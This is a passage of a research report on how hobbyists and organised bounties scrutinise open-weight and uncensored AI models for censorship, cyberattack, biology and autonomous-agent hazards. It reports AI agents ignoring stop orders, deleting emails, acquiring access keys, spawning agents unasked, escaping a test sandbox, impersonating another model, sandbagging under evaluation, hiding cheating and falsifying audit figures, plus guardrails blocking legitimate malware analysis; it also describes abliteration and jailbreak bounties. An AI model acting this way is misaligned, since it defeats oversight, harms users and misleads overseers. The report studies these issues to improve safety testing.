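A developer known as xlr8harder has compared many more models. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes an early test by the developer, which used 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on internet censorship. Answers varied with the language of the request, even for an American model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The tests used different models and questions, so they don't show whether language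 matters in general.

The developer's later project, SpeechMap, compares how models handle controversial subjects and can show changes between versions. According to *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*, xlr8harder found that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most censored model yet on criticism of the Chinese government. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) used SpeechMap's data to show that an update to another DeepSeek model, V3, was more evasive than the original. China Media Project thought the likely reason was that Chinese government bodies had begun using DeepSeek's models widely, but the test results can't show why the model changed.

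In this case, crowd scrutiny worked much as its defenders say it should. An outsider examined successive releases, found a change and published it, and researchers and journalists followed up. Willingness to answer was also the right thing to measure, because the suspected fault was that the models would not discuss certain subjects.

A refusal count measures only part of political censorship. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* describes a model, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, repeats propaganda about Taiwan and Xinjiang, and deflects questions about Xi Jinping. A test that checks only for refusals would record the propaganda as compliance.

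*Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs* scores the content of answers instead, using an AI judge. Bias varied widely among the Chinese models, with qwen3-32b scoring far less biased than minimax-m2.7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored as the least biased of all, and the write-up gives its close relation to the judge as an explanation.

Such refusals also occur in non-Chinese models. In tests reported by Fortune (2026), Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for flyers criticising Xi but fulfilled every request for such flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles.

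### Who can grade the answers

The UGI Leaderboard and its imitation check factual accuracy more directly than the other community tests. The roleplay tests check it only in passing, and Lin's list records whether a model refuses. Hobbyists are well qualified to grade the answers to much of what they ask. Readers of erotic fiction can tell whether a scene works, and anyone can compare an answer about Tiananmen with published histories.

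The same people may be unable to grade an answer about growing a pathogen, because a confident mistake and a correct instruction can look alike to someone without laboratory training. Experts can do some of the grading in advance by writing questions with an answer key. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written with a consortium of specialists. A hobbyist with an answer key can score a model on such questions without understanding them. But the key covers only the listed choices, so it doesn't help the hobbyist judge the advice a model gives when someone describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong.

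## How much attention do biology, cyberattack and autonomous action get?

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, cybersecurity tools that use uncensored models outnumber programs for sexual roleplay and stories by almost three to one. This suggests that hobbyists are interested in more than sex, swearing and politics. But a person can build a hacking tool without finding out how dangerous its model is. Interest in hacking also isn't evidence of interest in biology or autonomous action, so each hazard needs a separate answer.

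### What people build with uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted uncensored models on Hugging Face and the GitHub applications built on them between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models, 8,164 copies repackaged for ordinary computers, and 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model.

General chatbots made up 37% of the applications. Cybersecurity tools accounted for 16%, or 257, and document-processing programs for another 16%. Only 92, less than 6%, were for sexual roleplay or stories, and nine were malware generators. The sexual projects were also less popular. They averaged 3.7 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and the most popular had 81, compared with 201 for a program called BLACKHATGOD Master Hacker GPT.

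10a Labs classed 411 applications, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of guardrails. At least 145 of these must have had a purpose other than cyberattack, because the full set contained only 266 cybersecurity tools and malware generators. The company labelled the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

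These figures refute the simplest version of the neglect claim, that hobbyists ignore hacking altogether. But a count of applications overstates how common hacking is relative to sex, because a program that scans a network needs its own code, while someone who wants an erotic story can ask any general chatbot for one. The figures therefore don't show that hobbyists are more interested in hacking than in sex. In OpenRouter's records of what people send to open models, roleplay was the largest use.

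The census has other weaknesses. The AI model GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass, and 10a Labs didn't compare its labels with human judgements or measure its error rate. The search covered only public code, so it missed anything people keep on their own machines. The census doesn't show what the owners of the roughly 600 general chatbots ask them. It also doesn't separate hobbyists from security professionals, students and criminals, and some of the activity is commercial. For example, the company Venice.ai commissioned its own uncensored model, and 77 of the GitHub projects use either that model or the company's paid service.

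### An earlier count by hand

Human reviewers had previously found much less malicious software. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models, and two security professionals reviewed the 1,045 repositories found. They confirmed 229 applications and judged 14 of them, about 6%, malicious. Of those 14, eleven were for sexual roleplay, three were for sexual stories, and none was for hacking.

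Timing may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues' data on models end in July 2025. 10a Labs reports that developers were publishing 140 to 188 new applications a month by late 2025, up from about 30 in mid-2024. 10a Labs also searched more widely and included applications that only recommended an uncensored model. But its AI classifier may simply have been more likely than a human reviewer to label a security tool malicious. Checking a sample of the 257 cybersecurity tools by hand would test this.

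Lin and colleagues also identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and searched the uploaders' descriptions and tags for keywords indicating each model's functions. A model could count towards several functions.

| Declared function | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual roleplay | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Sexual storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
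| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

In this count, models for sexual roleplay outnumber those for offensive cybersecurity by more than eight to one. The researchers checked 100 models by hand and found that the keyword method was right for 93. However, about three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed versions of other models, so a popular model is counted many times. Lin and colleagues also use "uncensored" more broadly than this report does, to include models that never had guardrails.

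The two studies can both be right about the balance between sex and hacking, because an attack tool doesn't need a model made for attacks. The developer of BLACKHATGOD also published HYDRAX Advanced Malware Generator GPT. Both programs run on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, a general-purpose uncensored model, so a count of model descriptions would miss them. 10a Labs attributes the malicious part to the instructions, connected tools and interface that the developer added.

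Paying customers and criminals have a similar mix of interests. Of 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual roleplay and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings that mentioned such models, mostly for erotic roleplay, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build their own versions of commercial criminal chatbots. The researchers picked these forums because they were known for promoting malicious AI services, so the listings are a poor guide to hobbyists in general.

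### Models advertised for cyberattack

By the autumn of 2026, some uploaders were openly promoting models for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) describes several of these models in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a report for the news site Transformer. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model known for its hacking scores, that an uploader called Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration finds and suppresses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. Another altered GLM-5.3 from Audnai stayed up, as did other people's models with similar labels.

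Such models are now quick to produce, because a free program called Heretic reduces abliteration to one command. According to 10a Labs, the number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before Heretic's release in November 2025 to about 338 afterwards. In July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with a related term. These tags indicate only that someone has removed the guardrails, so most of this growth is not evidence of interest in hacking.

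Some uploaders do report tests. Audnai claims that one altered model refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader dealignai made a different GLM-5.3 derivative and claims to have tested it by generating working ransomware, keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and tools for guessing passwords.

### Attack tools and knowledge about models

Someone who builds an attack tool learns whether it suits their own purpose. To help others judge a model's cyber risk, they would have to give the model defined tasks, record how often it succeeded and how much help it needed, and publish the results. Ideally they would also run the same tasks on an older model to see what the new one adds.

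Audnai's 7.5%, like most of the community's leaderboards, measures willingness. Dealignai's claim is about ability, which makes it more relevant, but it comes from people promoting their own model. Even if it is true, one working piece of ransomware doesn't show how often the model succeeds or whether last year's model could have done the same. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, which Stokel-Walker also reports, is more useful for deciding whether to release a model. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but another team could repeat the test to check the figure.

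Interest in unrestricted security tools also does not imply an interest in attacking anyone. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026, the company's staff first asked frontier models to help analyse the attack. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), guardrails blocked the work because it involved malware. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. A hobbyist who defends a home server has the same reason to want a model that will discuss malware.

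Outsiders can also study security thoroughly without testing what any model can do. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a remote-control program for Windows computers at the end of model files.

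Cyberattack therefore gets real attention from people outside the big developers, but much of that effort goes into making tools and advertising models, and it produces few measurements that others can use.

### Biology

Neither count has a category for biology. 10a Labs' types of application include chatbots, cybersecurity, document processing, coding and sexual content. Of Lin and colleagues' ten functions, the closest to biology is medical advice and anatomy, with 390 models, almost as many as offensive cybersecurity. A model can talk freely about drug doses or the human body and still be far from able to help someone recreate a pathogen.

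The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) describes other uses of uncensored models. People on X said they had generated pornography. Someone in a chat room that supports the Islamic State claimed to have researched the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted AI help with scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. The explosives case is alarming, but the person appears to be a would-be attacker rather than a hobbyist testing a model. None of the cases involves biology.

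The same story mentions weapons of mass destruction only in a politician's remark. In April 2026, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software could help people build those weapons. His reaction shows that the demonstration was frightening, but it doesn't measure what the models know about biology.

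Professional researchers can leave out biology too. To confirm that their models were uncensored, Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of 84 models, with five requests from each of 11 categories. There was no separate category for biology, but there was one for malware, and the models answered 89% of the malware requests without a refusal.

All this is consistent with hobbyists almost completely ignoring biology, but it is weak evidence that they do. Lin and colleagues based their list of functions on tags that uploaders had chosen, so the missing category suggests that uploaders rarely advertise models for dangerous biology. Any who have tried it may have good reasons not to advertise it. Someone who runs a general chatbot on a home computer and asks it about a biological virus leaves no public trace. About a quarter of 10a Labs' applications fall under coding or other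 specialised uses, which could include a few biology projects.

Neither study was designed to collect test results. If a hobbyist ran the biology questions from WMDP, the Center for AI Safety's multiple-choice test, and posted the score on a model's page or in a forum thread, a count of tags and applications would miss it. The claim that hobbyists neglect these topics is most plausible for biology, but the evidence is mainly that biology doesn't appear in studies that weren't designed to find it.

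### Agents that people run at home

Autonomous action gets a different kind of attention because people come across it while trying to do something else. OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025, turns a language model into a personal assistant. Users install it on their own machines and can give it access to files, email, messaging accounts and the command line. It works with both open and closed models.

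OpenClaw owners have reported a wide range of security problems. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. Two AI models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 reports labelled as security issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. They checked several hundred of the rejected Reddit posts by hand and found nothing relevant, but more than 20,000 were rejected in all, so they could still have missed a hundred or more relevant posts.

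In one post, an owner complained that the assistant had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. In another, an agent got stuck repeating a failed step overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. The researchers extracted 543 suggestions for dealing with such problems from members' comments to each other. The most common was to give the agent only the access it needs, and the second most common was to run it in an isolated environment.

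This is impressive crowd scrutiny of a program. People noticed faults, described them in public and proposed fixes, and the project's developers had closed 137 of the 180 GitHub issues by the time the researchers collected them. But it is much less useful as scrutiny of models. Akhond and colleagues sorted the problems by type of software weakness. The largest group, 35% of the total, concerned who or what had access, and a fault such as an exposed control panel is equally dangerous whichever model is behind it.

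A second collection relates more closely to the fear that AI will act against its user's wishes. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't share. They gathered posts on X that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation, and an AI model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. In a trial on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

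There were 698 separate incidents with a score of 5 or more between October 2025 and March 2026, rising from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. The increase in incidents could reflect worse behaviour, but it could equally come from more people using agents or from better reporting. Three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum. Many may have been failures to understand an instruction, a possibility that Shaffer Shane and colleagues take seriously.

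Several incidents resemble early steps in the threat model for autonomous action:

- An OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop.
- Another OpenClaw agent published malicious packages to a public software library and kept acting after its user told it to stop.
- An agent ignored its user's commands to stop, signed up for an email service and began obtaining an access key for itself.
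- An agent called JARVIS set up a second agent on cloud servers without asking for approval.

None of these cases was close to catastrophic. JARVIS, for example, started another agent on infrastructure it already had access to, which is much easier than copying a model's weights to a machine outside its operator's control. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm they found was minor or reversible.

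The incident with the highest score, an 8, began when an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. He wrote up what had happened, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not appear to call for such behaviour. This public follow-up let outsiders check whether the owner had told the agent to behave this way, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues still identify the agent by its GitHub persona rather than its model.

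### Which model did it?

An incident can inform a decision about releasing weights only if it is tied to a particular open model, and it seldom is. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues' examples name a model, it is usually a closed one such as Claude or Gemini. One exception involves Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which releases open-weight models. A user asked a Kimi agent to start Claude Opus, but the agent failed to do so and then posed as Opus for seven hours. The summary of the incident gives no version number, and a later Kimi model might behave quite differently.

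Even owners may not know which model was running. OpenClaw can switch to a backup model when the first returns nothing, and one user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) described the result as "no error, just the wrong model answering". An agent's own account is also unreliable. *ClawSafety* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead OpenClaw agents, and the agents' reports often didn't match what they had done. This is a problem for incident reports that rely mainly on an agent's account of what it did wrong.

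Separating the model's contribution from the software's requires repeating the same task with the same permissions and changing only the model. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) did this by putting a live OpenClaw agent through 12 attack scenarios with each of four closed models, two from Anthropic and one each from Google and OpenAI. Corrupting one part of the agent's stored skills, identity or knowledge raised the average success rate of attacks from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%.

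The most serious autonomous incident of 2026 in these accounts also came from a closed developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent behind July's break-in was running on OpenAI models that had escaped a restricted environment during testing by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Hobbyists' reports from the preceding months described many agents that ignored instructions, but nothing on that scale.

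### Attention by hazard

In this table, the last column rates the evidence about hobbyists' attention, which is separate from how dangerous the hazard is.

| Hazard | Amount of attention | Kind of attention | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No sign of any in the two counts of uncensored models | None recorded; models for medical advice come nearest | Weak, because neither count looked for biology tests and private questions leave no trace |
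| Cyberattack | Substantial: 257 public tools and 413 models described as suited to offensive security | Mostly building tools and advertising models, with few measurements others can use | Good that the interest exists; weak on its size, because the machine and human counts disagree |
| Autonomous action | Moderate: 162 Reddit posts on OpenClaw's security and 698 incidents reported on X, across open and closed models | Mostly accidental, from people whose agents misbehaved in ordinary use | Good that people notice and report mishaps; weak on which open models, if any, were responsible |

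## Why do hobbyists leave some hazards alone, and what changes when organisers set the target?

Hobbyists build hacking tools around open-weight models and complain in public when their agents misbehave, but there is hardly any public evidence that they test what models know about biological weapons. They may not be asking the relevant questions, they may not recognise a dangerous answer, or they may recognise one and not tell anyone.

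Each failure needs a different remedy. A prize can persuade people to look for hazards, but it won't help a roleplayer tell a working laboratory procedure from nonsense. Someone who can't judge an answer needs an expert or a reliable automatic grader, and someone who is nervous about publishing needs legal protection or a confidential place to send the finding.

### Why hobbyists may not look

People mostly test a model where it gets in their way. A crime novelist runs into refusals over violence and looks for a model that refuses less. Few people have an everyday reason to ask how to grow a pathogen, so most never find out how the model would respond. The reaction to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fits this pattern. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, noticed some hostility from the open-source community, where people felt the model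 was "too safe to be useful". That complaint is about what the model wouldn't do for its users, and people can make it without thinking about attackers.

The same explanation accounts for much of the difference between hazards. People who run a home server or study security have ordinary reasons to ask about malware, and someone whose agent deletes a few hundred emails is very likely to notice. Presumably far fewer people do laboratory work at home, which would be the nearest equivalent in biology.

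Professionals also test what they already know how to test. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is an interview study of red-teamers, who attack a system as an adversary would to find its faults. Interviewees with a background in reinforcement learning treated the work as an exploration problem, while those trained in language processing treated it as a classification task. A hobbyist with a background in fiction or web development will likewise bring habits from that field.

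Hardware may discourage some tests. The smaller gpt-oss model, with about 20 billion parameters, runs on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the larger one needs 80 gigabytes, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). Hobbyists who can only run small models may not test them for dangerous knowledge because they expect them to fail any serious test. But the limit applies to hacking as well as biology, so it can't explain why one gets so much more attention than the other. Hobbyists can also rent access to larger models through services such as OpenRouter.

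Another possible reason is that many hobbyists think the danger is exaggerated, as some members of r/LocalLLaMA did when they called safety a pretext. Weedon (2025), a safety professional, takes a more careful view in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. She accepts that keeping dangerous capabilities from determined attackers is important, but objects when hypothetical worst cases consistently overshadow harms that are already happening. A hobbyist who agrees could reasonably choose other tests. Yet a sceptic also has a motive to test a model on biology, because a poor result would be a good argument against restricting it. It is not known how many hobbyists skip such tests out of disbelief.

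### Rules that deter testers

The evidence that rules deter testers comes almost entirely from closed models. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, company policies bar researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended the accounts of researchers working in good faith, without warning or a chance to appeal. They also describe an incentive to study less important risks, because milder subjects are less likely to get testers into trouble. This is the clearest version of the argument that rules lead testers to neglect some hazards, but they based it on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and they were arguing for a change in the rules.

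In October 2024, however, US copyright officials refused to exempt AI researchers from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans people from circumventing technical locks on software. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, one reason was that there was too little evidence that the section significantly deterred testing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the officials also said common techniques, including jailbreak prompts, do not violate the section. Other anti-hacking laws may still apply.

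Most of this hardly applies to someone who has downloaded a model, because the developer can't see their prompts and has no account to suspend. Criminal law and the rules of any website where they publish results still apply, and some may worry about how a hard drive full of questions about anthrax would look. If company rules were the main deterrent, outsiders would test weapons questions most freely on open-weight models. But the large crowd tests of weapons questions described below all involved closed models, and in each case the company had invited people to try.

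### Answers that an amateur can't judge

When Anthropic asked the public to attack one of its systems in February 2025, participants got quick verdicts from an automated grader. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) points out that a real attacker would have no such help and could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much harder and slower. An honest hobbyist has the same problem recognising a correct answer, and should not follow the instructions to find out.

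Hacking is easier to check because a program either gets into a test machine or it doesn't, and a hobbyist can safely set up such a machine at home. With agents, the damage is usually visible, but its cause may be unclear.

Hobbyists are probably also less likely to test for a hazard when they can't tell whether the model's answers are correct. The amateur attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed liked games that they could tell they had won. Someone who can't judge an answer about a pathogen can't tell whether they have succeeded, so even a curious person has reason to move on to something more rewarding.

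### Findings that stay private

In the same 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who were so unsure of the norms that they delayed publication or shared results only with a small group, such as close personal contacts. This happened most with the most sensitive findings, so the most dangerous behaviour is probably the most underreported.

People who do want to report something may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, and even fewer knew about the bodies that coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Four systems took reports only about the operator's own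 products, so someone with a finding about another company's open-weight model would have to report it elsewhere.

Open weights also create a disclosure problem that no reporting form can solve. In ordinary software security, a researcher tells the company, waits for a fix and then publishes. With an open-weight model, the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting doesn't make publishing safe. Announcing that a model gives excellent advice on a pathogen would also tell attackers which model to get. A responsible hobbyist might therefore stay quiet indefinitely. Nobody knows how often this happens, because surveys of public posts miss findings that people kept to themselves.

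### Telling people what to look for

Organised events change only some of these conditions, so they are a rough test of the explanations. If a prize for a named hazard brings in findings from people who already had the model and the skill, they probably hadn't tested that hazard before because their attention was elsewhere. If an event works only because the organiser marks the answers, hobbyists lacked the expertise.

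In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming efforts, 38 using people and 190 using automated attackers. They conclude that which risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit the harms that participants can bring to light. At one extreme, Anthropic's 2022 study asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". Other exercises name a single risk and list its subcategories. Open-ended instructions let participants choose the hazard. The amateurs interviewed by Inie and colleagues had the same freedom, and they chose drug recipes and advice on raising the dead.

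Feffer and colleagues also tried 45 versions of real instructions in a simulation, with one AI model attacking five open-weight models 22,500 times. The attacker and its method stayed the same, but the wording of the instructions changed the results. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included definitions of the harm. Human attackers might respond differently, and a higher success rate doesn't mean that the attacks covered more hazards.

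### Five programmes compared

The largest recent programmes include OpenAI's challenge on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model; biology and weapons bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic; and a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a much cheaper programme.

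| Programme | Models | Target | Who took part | Prize money | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic public demo, February 2025 | Closed | Eight questions about chemical weapons | 339 people | $55,000 paid | AI grader, then Anthropic's review |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, March–April 2025 | 22, mostly closed | Agents breaking rules in 44 set scenarios | Almost 2,000 people | $171,800 | AI graders, with appeals to UK AISI staff |
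| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b challenge, August 2025 | Open-weight | Hidden misbehaviour, such as deception | More than 600 submissions | $500,000 fund | Expert panel |
| Palisade Misalignment Bounty, August–September 2025 | Closed | Agents pursuing unintended goals | 295 submissions | $3,750 paid | AI grader, then people |
| OpenAI biology bounties, 2025–2026 | Closed | Five or ten biology or chemistry questions | Approved applicants | Top prize $25,000, later $50,000 | Success on OpenAI's own questions |

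**The gpt-oss challenge** is the most relevant to hobbyists because OpenAI explicitly invited them, along with researchers and developers, and chose a model that many could run at home. According to Infosecurity Magazine, participants could submit up to five problems, each with a report that others could reproduce, and judges considered how severe, widespread and novel the harm was. The suggested topics included hidden motivations and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. None of this was about sexual content or swearing, and Weedon criticised OpenAI for putting so little emphasis on familiar harms such as misinformation.

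MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the event attracted over 5,900 participants. Durner's account of taking part, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, puts the number of submissions at more than 600. Some entrants worked in teams, and many others probably signed up and never finished. The judges gave Durner an honourable mention, and his *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* says they singled out his work on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. In his tests, the model's behaviour changed when it appeared to be under evaluation. Other entries exposed weaknesses in guardrails that depend on the model reasoning about its own rules.

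A prize can direct a crowd towards autonomous misbehaviour in an open-weight model, which hobbyists otherwise seem to come across mainly by accident. It's less clear that the entrants were hobbyists. The team in MCML's announcement came from a university research group in Munich, and one of the ten winning entries came from Holistic AI, a company working with University College London. Both had reasons to publicise their success, so they may not be typical. Still, half a million dollars can attract professionals who would never otherwise have looked at the model, and their findings are weak evidence of what hobbyists could already have done.

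A smaller event, at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024, had a similar outcome. Participants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel judged the flaws they reported. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account, describes the testing software provided as a huge help to those willing to learn it. Organisers can supply tools as well as money, both of which a hobbyist working alone may lack.

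**The weapons bounties** were narrower. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model past its safeguards on every question in a set. Anthropic's earlier bounty offered up to $15,000 and named weapons and cybersecurity as targets. Anthropic reports that in a two-month exercise, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak. The public demo of February 2025 used a version that refused fewer harmless questions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, an average of about 11 hours each. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts the four winners as teams.

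These people evidently didn't need to be chemists, because the grader judged whether each answer shared enough detail with one from a model without safeguards. This was a limited substitute for expertise, since a participant could win by extracting the same mistake the unguarded model had made. The grader also refused to mark about 1% of submissions, though Anthropic found that running it again would have changed only 0.26% of results.

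OpenAI's bounties began with a similar design but became more private. The 2025 bounty for ChatGPT agent invited people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions. A second bounty, for GPT-5, had nearly the same terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. The announcement contains no results from the earlier rounds.

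All these bounties test the safeguards around a closed model, and none measures how much information the model contains. Testing safeguards makes sense for a company that controls access to its model. For an open-weight model, safeguards matter less than the information it contains, because users can train out the refusals and leave off any separate filter. No event in the table paid people to find out how useful an open-weight model would be to someone attempting a biological attack, so these events can't show whether a prize would fill the biggest gap in hobbyists' testing.

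The agent competition came closer to a general measure of rule-breaking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model for every type of target behaviour. The scenarios involved simulated tools and everyday failures, such as an assistant disclosing another patient's medical records. These are real security problems, but they are a long way from a system that copies itself to new machines and resists shutdown.

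Gray Swan (2025) awarded prizes to 161 people. Some prizes went to beginners for their first successful attack, and the top ten participants won fast-tracked job interviews. Attacks succeeded in 1.47% of chats with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6.49% of chats with the least resistant, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Participants used the same website to attack open-weight and closed models, and didn't know which model they were attacking.

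Small prizes can be enough to get people to test a hazard that organisers choose. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) asked the public for clear examples of agents pursuing goals nobody had intended, and ran each submission on an agent built with OpenAI's closed o3 model. Nine submissions won between $250 and $1,000. In the top entry, an agent told to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the file recording that it had cheated. In another, an agent auditing a company's transactions loosened the definition of a suspicious payment. When the report still gave a total of zero, the agent changed the figure to five by hand, and the report passed. When asked about its work afterwards, the agent didn't mention loosening the definition.

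Each example came with the files needed to run it again, so these examples are much easier to check than screenshots on social media. The collection shows that an agent can behave in these ways, but not how often it does, because contributors could revise their scenarios until the agent misbehaved. The organisers also favoured cases with the potential to go viral and didn't test variations of the prompts.

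### What the prizes paid for

Rewards attract attention more easily than they attract expertise. Every programme with published figures drew hundreds of people or submissions, even when the rewards were small, but the organisers supplied the expertise by writing the questions and arranging the marking. Participants in the gpt-oss challenge had to do more, finding a fault and explaining it themselves, and the known winners seem correspondingly specialised.

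Reporting improved too, because everyone who wanted a prize had to tell the organiser what they had found. How much became public varied. Palisade published its submissions, and entrants in the gpt-oss challenge posted write-ups. Gray Swan published overall results but kept seven of the 22 models anonymous at the developers' request, and gave the full set of attacks to the companies that sponsored the event. Under OpenAI's current biology programme, participants agree not to discuss confidential findings. That may well be the responsible choice for biology, but crowd scrutiny depends on findings becoming public. Biology is the hazard about which hobbyists publish least, and a paid programme may add nothing to the public record.

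### Legal protection and reporting channels

The best-known proposal for protecting testers is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Universities or non-profits could decide which testers to trust, or companies could offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspend. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection.

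In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a standard text that companies can use to promise not to sue over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The US Justice Department had already said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, a HackerOne executive says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The new text is voluntary and applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it seems not to cover a model running on a hobbyist's own computer.

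Safe harbours therefore address a problem that hobbyists with open-weight models mostly don't have. These hobbyists more urgently need someone to report to. *FLARE-AI* is named after a reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built for this purpose. The form has only six required fields, allows anonymity, and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Users can also download the report and deliver it themselves. The form accepts reports of hazards that haven't yet harmed anyone, so a hobbyist could use it to report that a model gives worryingly good advice about an attack.

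Even if the downloaded copies can't be fixed, a developer who receives such a report could have specialists check the finding before releasing its next model, and a website could stop hosting the files. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports. The people they consulted worked mainly in North America and Europe. None of the seven AI developers among them was Chinese, although Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai make some of the open-weight models that hobbyists use most.

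## What does it take to measure these hazards?

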